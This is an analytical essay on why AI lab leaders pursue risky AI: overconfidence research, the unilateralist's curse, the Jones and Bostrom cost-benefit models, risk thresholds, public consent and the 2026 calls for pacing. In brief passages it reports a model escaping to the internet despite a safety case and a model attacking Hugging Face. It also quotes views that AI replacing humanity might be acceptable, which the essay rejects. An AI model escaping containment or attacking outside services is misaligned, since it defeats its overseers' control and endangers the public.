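An AI disaster that killed everyone would also kill the developers, which ought to restrain even those who care little about strangers. Three beliefs could weaken that restraint: "I can steer this safely", "I can escape if it goes wrong" and "my own part makes no difference". These beliefs lead to different behaviour, though critics tend to lump them together as arrogance. People who trust their own steering want to be in charge, people with an escape route can tolerate more risk to others, and people who feel irrelevant see little reason to turn down the salary. Nobody can consistently believe both that they can steer AI away from disaster and that their choices make no difference.

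### Everyone else's bad luck

Much of the evidence that people underestimate their own risks goes back to the psychologist Neil Weinstein. In a 1980 study, he had 258 students compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. The good events included owning a home and living past 80, and the bad ones included lung cancer and a heart attack before 40. Accurate answers would have averaged out to "the same as other people". Instead, the students showed what psychologists call unrealistic optimism, thinking on average that good events were more likely to happen to them and bad ones less likely.

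Later researchers have doubted that people are being optimistic when most of them rate their own risk as below average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, use the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. They imagine that everyone knows whether they will get it and honestly rates their chance from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6% circle +3. The other 94% circle −1, because their risk is zero, which is only a little below the average of 6%. The mean answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1, or −0.76, which looks like optimism even though nobody has made a mistake.

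In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus asked 50 students about 28 events and found that an event's rarity affected their answers more than its desirability. The students thought rare events were less likely to happen to them than to other people and common events more likely, whether the events were good or bad. But when the students estimated their own chances and other people's separately, they showed the usual optimism. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that corrected for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism.

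The same problem affects any judgment about AI developers. Suppose four of five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the fifth has a 42% chance. The average is 10%, so four of the five can truthfully say they are safer than average. If all five say it, one is wrong, but no one can tell which from the claim alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless suspect that optimism is a large part of the explanation. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* they compare lab leaders to a contractor who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of setbacks at 20% at worst. They think founders of all sorts of companies overestimate their chances, because people who do so are more likely to try. They don't think AI attracts unusually reckless people, but most founders in other fields lose only money if they are wrong.

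They also give examples of inventors who misjudged dangers to themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. These cases show that personal danger does not always deter enthusiasts, but we can't tell from them how often it fails to, because nobody has counted the inventors who stopped out of fear.

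Anaesthesia may be a closer comparison to AI. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients died from it, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Anaesthetists knew the figure and had studied the problem extensively, but they didn't adopt a simple set of monitoring standards until the 1980s. Deaths then fell about a hundredfold. One explanation for the delay is that anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that was good by the standards of medicine. People can get used to a risk even when they know how large it is, and this may be true of AI leaders who quote high odds of catastrophe and sound relaxed about them.

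### The feeling of control

Unlike Weinstein's students, who were mostly thinking about things that might happen to them, developers are thinking about something they are making, and people may be especially confident about outcomes they believe they control. The psychologist Ellen Langer studied this in 1975 with games of pure chance. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a football player's picture on it. Twenty-seven chose their own card, and the experimenter picked cards for another 26. Langer then asked what price they would accept to sell the ticket back. Those who had chosen their card wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

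In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, she offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Langer called the mistake an illusion of control.

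A sense of control can also make people less afraid. Air enriched with carbon dioxide can cause severe anxiety in patients with panic disorder. In a study that Clark and Wohl cite, patients who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas felt much less panic, even though the dial did nothing. An executive who can order a pause or approve a release has some real control, but it might still make them less afraid than they should be.

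Langer's finding about choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their predictions beforehand. In one, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. They bet 21 cents on average, whether they had picked the number or received it at random. Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's office workers may simply have liked the player on their card, or feared they would regret selling a ticket that later won.

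In a few of the later experiments, which hid a prize in one of several boxes, some people did think the box they had chosen was more likely to contain it, but they had thought so before they chose. Clark and Wohl accept this result but doubt that it contradicts Langer much, since gamblers who pick a birthday as a lucky number also have their beliefs before they choose. If founders are like these participants, people who already believe they can control AI start AI companies, rather than coming to believe it by running one.

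The word "illusion" also fits AI developers less well than it fits lottery players, because developers choose the training data, the safeguards and the release date, and these choices affect the outcome. They are more like poker players, who often overestimate their skill but do have some. OpenAI's safety case in September 2026 assumed that a model could not reach the internet, but the model did. OpenAI had overestimated its control, though it still had enough to stop the run.

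### Chief executives and finance chiefs

Economists have studied overconfidence in people whose jobs are closer to Altman's or Amodei's. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) examined 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They judged each chief executive's confidence by how long the executive held share options, rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Executives already have much of their wealth and career tied to the company, so a cautious one cashes in the options once the share price has risen enough. Some kept them until they were about to expire, and usually lost money as a result.

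Companies run by these confident executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company. If a typical company had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, 65% higher odds would raise that chance to about 15.5%. Investors also liked their deals less. The buyer's shares lost 0.90% on average over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for other executives.

Malmendier and Tate considered whether the executives had good private information instead, but then the executives should have made money on their options. They also considered a taste for risk, but that didn't fit well with the executives' preference for paying in cash and for buying companies in unrelated industries. This is fairly good evidence that some chief executives overestimate what they can do. The test would not work on Altman, who says he holds no direct stake in OpenAI.

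Another form of overconfidence is being too sure of a forecast, whether it is hopeful or gloomy. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives every quarter for ten years. They asked each for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In more than 13,300 forecasts, the range contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past returns spanned 42.2 points. Executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies' projects, and some evidence suggested that they invested more.

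Only 5 to 8% of the executives replied to a typical survey, so the exact figures may not apply to all of them. But the pattern lasted in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), which followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years and 14,800 forecasts. On average, their forecasts were neither too high nor too low. After the market surprised them, they gave considerably wider ranges the next time, but these were still too narrow.

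None of these studies tested the heads of AI developers, and the results apply to them only in part. Finance chiefs learn every year whether they were right and are still too sure, while a forecast of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful. That suggests AI leaders would be at least as badly calibrated. But their public estimates of the chance of catastrophe are wide. Legg's ran from 5% to 50%, and a leader who gives a double-digit chance of disaster is far from certain of success. If lab leaders are overconfident, they are more likely to be overconfident about particular things, such as whether a monitoring system will catch the next failure. Pachocki admitted to a mistake of this kind when he said OpenAI had underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face.

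Promotion may also favor overconfident people in any risky industry. Ben-David and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor that managers who take large risks are either promoted to the top or fired, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. The AI industry may select for confidence even more strongly. Its leaders bet correctly that larger networks would keep improving when few others believed it. Their success is good evidence that they can judge what AI can do, but weaker evidence that they can control it.

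### Five honest estimates

Competition among developers can produce reckless decisions even if none of them is overconfident. Suppose five developers could each take a step that would do more harm than good, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model. Each has an 80% chance of correctly judging it too dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. That chance would be 20% with one developer and about 89% with ten.

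The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It is a selection effect, because the outcome depends on the most favourable of the five estimates instead of the average. Suppose the step's true value is −0.84 and each developer's estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. These numbers give each developer the same 80% chance of judging the step harmful. The highest of the five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, or +0.32. The developer who goes ahead may have reasoned as carefully as the others and just been unlucky.

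The five developers might agree to act only if at least three of them thought the step was safe. The chance of taking the harmful step would then fall from 67% to about 6%. The rule would also sometimes block a good step. If each developer had an 80% chance of recognising a good step, a majority would approve it 94% of the time, whereas at least one of the five would almost always take it if each acted alone. Occasionally missing a good step seems acceptable when the harm from a bad one would be permanent.

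Real developers read the same research, hire from one another and use similar tests, so their judgments are not independent. If all five always reached the same judgment, the chance of a harmful step would fall back to 20%. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, because the five companies could all miss the same danger.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg thought that people in this position should give weight to others' decisions to hold back. AI companies have trouble doing so because they rarely learn what a rival has decided not to build. They always learn what a rival has released, but a release is poor evidence that the rival thought the model safe, since the rival may have been worried and released it anyway for fear of falling behind.

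The same selection may have happened when the companies were founded. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and the people who started them had somehow convinced themselves that things would be fine. This selection effect is plausible but hard to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares can say that any worried founder, including Musk or Amodei, never really understood the threat.

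### Shelters and Mars

Some leaders have prepared for emergencies. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land on the California coast that he could fly to. He had in mind disasters such as an engineered virus, nuclear war and an attack by AI. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he had some reinforced underground basements but nothing he would call a bunker. Wired reported in 2023 that Zuckerberg was building a large underground shelter on his estate in Hawaii, which he has compared to a basement. The report did not connect the shelter with AI.

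The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2025 that Sutskever had told OpenAI researchers two years earlier that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI. In her account, he worried that governments would badly want the technology and that its scientists would need protection. The plan she describes would protect them from other people's reaction to AI, not from the AI itself.

According to a 2017 Vanity Fair article, Musk told Hassabis that one reason to colonise Mars was to have a refuge if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

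Whether a refuge would help depends on the disaster. A remote house with food and clean air might protect its owner during a pandemic or a few months of disorder, even if someone had used AI to cause it. It would do little against the danger that Altman described in 2015, in which a superhuman machine kills people because it can use the resources they depend on. Such a machine would have no reason to spare people in bunkers, and their filters, generators and guards would need outside supplies that might no longer be available. A shelter would not help either if AI gave one company or country permanent power over everyone else.

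A rough calculation illustrates how little safety a shelter adds. Suppose a leader expects a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance of a lesser catastrophe that kills a quarter of people. The leader's own risk of death is then 5% + 0.25 × 20%, or 10%. A shelter that halves the risk of dying in the lesser catastrophe lowers the total to 7.5%, which is still three quarters of the original risk.

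At a Wall Street Journal event in 2023, Altman said that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. So the shelters suggest that some leaders worry about disasters and have money to spend on preparing for them, but they are poor evidence that these leaders keep building AI because they expect to survive it.

Musk's remark that he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", even if AI turned out badly for humanity, sounds more like resignation than a plan to escape. He was speaking off the cuff, so the remark is limited evidence of his broader views. But a person who wants above all to witness superintelligence has a reason to prefer that it come soon. Waiting thirty years might make it safer for everyone else, but Musk, who was born in 1971, might not live to see it.

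### The engineer's bargain

An employee has less power than Musk and can more easily believe that one person's choice makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an engineer who expects some company to destroy the world anyway. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, the job offers this engineer a six- or seven-figure salary, interesting tools and the respect of important people, and perhaps power and fame if the company wins the race and nobody dies. On this reasoning, each engineer gains by joining, even though together they make the disaster more likely.

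Suppose that turning down the job would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. For the engineer, that is roughly the risk of dying in a long day's drive, and people accept such risks for much less than a million dollars. But taking the job adds the same risk for about 8 billion other people, which amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The figures are invented, but they show why the engineer can't conclude that the job does no harm just because it adds almost nothing to their own danger.

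The engineer could reply that the company will hire someone just as good, so the true effect is zero. That is reasonable for some jobs, but a company would not need to pay millions of dollars for a researcher it could easily replace. High pay is imperfect evidence, because it reflects what the researcher is worth to the company, and helping one company overtake another doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous. Still, the people who earn the most have the least reason to believe that their work makes no difference.

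Yudkowsky and Soares include this reasoning partly because some people in the labs say openly that the race is inevitable and they might as well enjoy it. Coxon is a counterexample, since he gave up valuable shares to leave.

The idea that taking part makes no difference explains the leaders' behavior even less well. Altman decided to release ChatGPT when most of his colleagues had doubts, and Amodei credits a handful of people with driving the field forward. Musk said that AI was happening whether he took part or not, but he also founded a company that has a large share of the world's AI chips. A leader who argues that the world is safer with a careful company at the front can't consistently claim that the company makes no difference.

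### Risk to oneself and to others

Surveys about AI often find that people expect it to affect others more than themselves. In the largest, from December 2022, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked workers what AI would do over the next twenty years. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) analysed about 5,100 of the answers and found that 71% of respondents expected a major impact on workers generally, but only 40% expected one on themselves.

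Both answers could be correct, even though the gap between them looks like unrealistic optimism. If AI transforms the jobs of 40% of workers and leaves the rest alone, 40% are right to expect a major effect on themselves, and it is still fair to call the effect on workers generally major. A plumber may also have good reasons to feel safer than a translator. Ford similarly argues that the gap can't count as bias unless somebody knows how exposed each worker is. The question was also about impact, which could be good or bad, so a worker who expected little impact may have been pessimistic about benefiting.

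Ford also found that the gap was smaller among people who used AI several times a day or more. Among lighter users, those who expected a major impact on workers in general were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to expect one on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. If using AI made people more aware that the danger applied to them, lab staff should be less likely than the public to think it will affect only others. But heavy users may have had more exposed jobs in ways the survey did not record.

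Other surveys point in the same direction but add little. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a representative survey by SWPS University in which Poles thought the risk from AI was lowest for themselves and those close to them, higher for someone in their city, higher still for a fellow citizen, and highest for a person somewhere in the world. The article gives no sample size or percentages. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, reports preliminary signs of the same pattern among music workers and students, but its researchers were still collecting data.

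People may also push away thoughts of their own death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans and found that warnings of extinction were the least likely to move them to act. The researchers suggest that reminders of death make people defensive. But many people may simply find extinction by AI hard to believe, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Lab leaders bring up extinction in interviews, so neither explanation seems to apply to them.

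The larger problem with applying these surveys to lab leaders is that extinction can't happen only to other people. A plumber may keep their job while a translator loses theirs, but anyone who sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone must also see at least a 10% chance that it will kill them. A leader could still believe that a rival's AI is more likely than their own to cause the disaster, but no survey of workers measures that belief.

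Pew's 2025 comparison of AI experts with the public covers a group a little closer to the people who build AI. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. The experts were less hopeful about the country than about themselves, with 56% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

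The two questions had different wording, so the 20-point difference between 76% and 56% is not an exact measure. It also may not reflect bias, because people who know how to build AI were among the best-paid workers in America when Pew asked them. Many could reasonably expect to do well out of a technology that left the country as a whole no better off. Pew did not report separately on the leaders of frontier developers, but they have even more to gain if AI turns out well, and that prospect can attract them even if they don't think they would survive a catastrophe.

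## Can the benefits justify going ahead at such odds?

A leader who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe can still defend building it by arguing that success would save more lives than the attempt puts at risk. This argument would apply even to a developer with no competitors, unlike the argument about careless rivals.

### The lives that delay would cost

Amodei has personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, with every year of delay many more families would lose someone to a disease that could have been cured.

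Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If AI eventually prevented half of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 2.6 million more deaths.

Faster growth could also transform the lives of poor people. At 2% a year, the American rate for the past 150 years, incomes double about every 35 years. At 10% a year, they would double about every seven. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, accept that growth on this scale might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. They also cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Slow adoption could hold these gains back, though,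 as could the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass.

Even with that delay, benefits of this size would be worth some risk. The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. After *T* years, people consume e^(*gT*) times as much as today if they survive, and their chance of surviving is e^(−δ*T*).

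To compare growth with survival, Jones measures the value of life with *v*, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. Running the AI for another year brings a gain of *g* and an expected loss of life worth δ × *v*, so the society should continue until *v* has risen to *g*/δ.

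Jones sets *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, and he admits he made up the risk figure. That makes *g*/δ equal to 10, so the society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ.

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and *v* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. To raise *v* by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. A society with these preferences should accept that risk to become 55 times richer.

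If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. Then *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The society should switch the AI off at that point, after four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years and a risk of about 2%.

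The answer is just as sensitive to the danger. Even with γ at 1, raising the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 1.5% cuts the best running time from 40 years to less than seven. At 2% the society should never switch the AI on, because *g*/δ falls to 5, below *v*, which is 6. Nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so this version of the model can't settle whether to go ahead.

Jones's second version treats AI as a single gamble that society either takes or permanently refuses. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

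| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth adds little to wellbeing. On a scale where death is 0, an average American's wellbeing is now 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, so doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%.

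Jones prefers values of γ above 1, because at 1 or below, immediate unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds "unappealing". If he is right, growth alone can't justify risks like the ones lab leaders quote. Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction, but if it were all extinction, the gamble would be worth taking only if AI also greatly lengthened lives. AI would probably have to slow ageing to do that, since curing major diseases might not be enough. A person cured of cancer at 85, for example, would soon face other illnesses.

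The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor ones. With γ at 2, somebody who consumes ten times the American average has a *v* of 69 and should refuse 10% growth if it carries a yearly risk above about 0.14%. So the wealthy people who run AI companies should be among the least willing to take this gamble, unless they mainly hope to live longer or to help other people.

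### Risky surgery

Bostrom's argument centers on longer life. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, he argues, building superintelligence is more like having dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, but everyone now alive will eventually die if medicine doesn't improve.

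The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Expected remaining life would then be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

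Most people would value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom accepts this, and notes that few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. But if years lose value at the rate health economists typically find, the limit on acceptable risk only drops from 97% to about 93%.

Such high limits depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI that didn't kill everyone had only a 1% chance of bringing such long lives, and otherwise left people with their 40 years, expected remaining life would be 53.6 years. By the same reasoning, people should then accept a 25% risk of immediate death. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that average years of life are a poor guide to what people want when a small chance of a huge gain dominates the average.

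Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the danger each year. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the drop in risk saves more people than ordinary causes kill that year. The table uses his simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 20%.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
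| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The second row depends on Bostrom's questionable assumption that one person in 40 dies each year, which he bases on the average person having 40 years left. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short wait than he assumes. With the actual death rate, about 0.75% a year, the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months, and a risk at launch of 6% instead of 19%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate will rise as people now alive grow older.

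Bostrom's more elaborate models are less sensitive to the death rate. In these models, researchers make the fastest progress on safety just after the first AGI exists, when they can study the real system. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by pushing the work towards less scrupulous developers or the military, or by turning into a permanent ban.

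He also points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from speed, while those who are young and comfortable lose less by waiting. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from faster medicine than most people alive. But in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

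### If future generations count

Waiting looks much better to somebody who also cares about people not yet born. If humanity would otherwise survive another million years at a steady population, delaying AI by a century would deprive at most 0.01% of those future lives of its benefits. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best from this perspective, and in his 2026 paper he leaves that perspective for later work.

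Jones found that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

The 91% figure is less alarming than it looks because it comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Concern for future generations may be a strong reason to build AI eventually, but it is a poor reason to hurry. People born in the year 3000 would get the same long lives if their ancestors built AI in 2126 instead of 2026, and they would be more likely to exist if the extra century made AI safer.

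### What engineers and regulators accept

Engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% is at least 10,000 times as high, although it has no stated period and concerns civilisation rather than one bridge.

The US Federal Aviation Administration allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing and landing safely, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. At that rate, a plane flying nonstop for a year would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, about 1% a year, is more than 1,000 times as high.

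American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Such an accident doesn't necessarily kill anyone, and the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths.

These comparisons do not prove that the risk from AI is unacceptable. Engineers can meet strict limits partly because they can learn from long records of failures, and participants at the AI Action Summit warned that similar thresholds would be hard to set for frontier AI. A society might also accept more danger from a technology that could cure cancer than from another bridge.

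CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. But no major jurisdiction had set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI by April 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Each AI developer therefore decides for itself how much danger the public should bear, and it profits if it goes ahead.

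### Did anyone ask the public?

A surgeon may operate despite a 10% risk of death because the patient has agreed to it. Researchers who test a dangerous drug can limit the risk to volunteers. An AI that might kill everyone also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, including children too young to consent.

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of the 933 Australians in a 2025 University of Queensland survey expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than commercial aviation.

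The multiple appears to come from comparing average deaths per year. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full Dreamliners a day. Forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% or more. If the catastrophe would kill a little over 2 billion people, a 2% chance spread over 75 years works out to 600,000 deaths a year.

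This is a reasonable way to put two different dangers on one scale, but the picture of daily crashes is misleading. Planes crash often enough for regulators to count the deaths, while the AI figure averages a 98% chance of no catastrophe with a 2% chance of an enormous one. The estimate also depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. And respondents give up nothing by saying that AI should be as safe as flying. In a discussion of an earlier wave of the survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers said they did not know whether people would have answered differently if the trade-offs had been clearer.

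Some questions in the 2025 survey did include a trade-off. Eighty per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the 20 extra years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%.

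Respondents who rejected the 1% risk may have had reasonable grounds. They may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or cared more about their grandchildren than about an extra 20 years for themselves. Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of these reasons because it measures only how long people now alive could expect to live.

In a poll from late January 2026, almost two thirds of Australians said AI was moving too fast, and 46% said its risks outweighed its benefits, according to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The campaign wants stricter rules, so it had an interest in this result, but the Queensland survey found similar concern. In that survey, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and only 23% trusted technology companies to make AI safe.

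Defenders of speed can reply that patients waiting for a cure have not consented to delay. They have a point, because any AI policy will impose something on people who disagree with it, and if everyone had a veto, nobody could build AI or ban it. Democracies usually settle such conflicts through elections and laws rather than leaving the choice to whichever company is most willing to proceed. Amodei agrees that "society must have a say" in how people use AI.

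### The view that replacement would be fine

All these calculations treat human extinction as a terrible loss, but a few people in the field have questioned that. In his quarrel with Musk, Larry Page reportedly said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, invited his audience to consider AIs taking over and killing everyone, then asked, "is it so bad?" He thought it arrogant to assume that humans should be the last form of intelligent life.

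Anyone who believes this can accept almost any odds, because they would see human extinction as a small loss as long as the machines flourished. But even if intelligent machines had valuable lives, that would not justify killing 8 billion people who want to go on living. The view also does little to explain the decisions of Altman, Amodei or Musk, who have all described human extinction as something to avoid.

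### Faster or slower

Jones's cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% apply to a choice between building AI now and never building it. Few people in the industry face that choice. Their usual decisions are whether to train the next model this month or next year, and how long to test it before release. Jones writes that it may be best to delay using AI until society can't lower the risk any further, and only then to apply calculations like his. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

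The deaths from delay can be compared directly with the deaths that extra safety would prevent. Even if AI ended all death the moment it arrived, a year's delay would result in about 62 million deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 83 million deaths on average, so a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If one year lowered the risk from 5% to 4%, waiting would save about 20 million more people than would die because of the delay, without counting anyone yet to be born.

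Racing probably increases the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress increases the danger because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would protect people from other catastrophes, which is another reason not to wait too long. But the experts in the Institute's study estimated that if AI's abilities advance rapidly, AI itself would account for about two thirds of this century's catastrophic risk.

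A race could also prevent the pause that Bostrom recommends. On his assumptions about safety progress, a developer that reached AGI with a 20% risk of disaster could reduce it to about 10% by waiting 16 months. A developer with a rival less than four months behind might feel able to wait only that long, which would leave the risk at about 14%. Bostrom thinks the leading developer's advantage is a few months. His advice to move quickly at first is much less attractive if competition prevents a later slowdown.

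Both economic models also assume that one decision-maker acts for everyone. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". A single company has much less influence over whether the world gets the benefits. If Anthropic's rivals would build powerful AI anyway, as Anthropic argues, they would presumably also find most of the cures. Anthropic could then credit its own decision to build only with the lives saved because the cures arrive sooner, and it would have to weigh those lives against any danger that its speed adds.

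## What happened when the leaders asked to be slowed down?

In 2026, several lab leaders asked governments to pace AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. A company can't decide this on society's behalf, but it can ask governments to decide for every developer at once. The request makes sense for a developer that races only because its rivals do, since a rule that slows everyone need not make any developer fall behind. The request also carries little risk of an actual slowdown if the government seems likely to refuse.

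### Four months of requests

OpenAI argued in a 3 June report that democratic governments, rather than "private companies acting alone", must settle the rules for AI. The next day Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. It promised to help build a credible way to do so, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that it gave no specifics. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and the company thought AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

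At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and the chief scientists of Meta AI and of Thinking Machines, a smaller rival. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

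The signatories asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, but not for the slowdown itself. People could sign even if they believed the tools would never be needed, which probably helped so many people from competing companies agree. Some wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the labs would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

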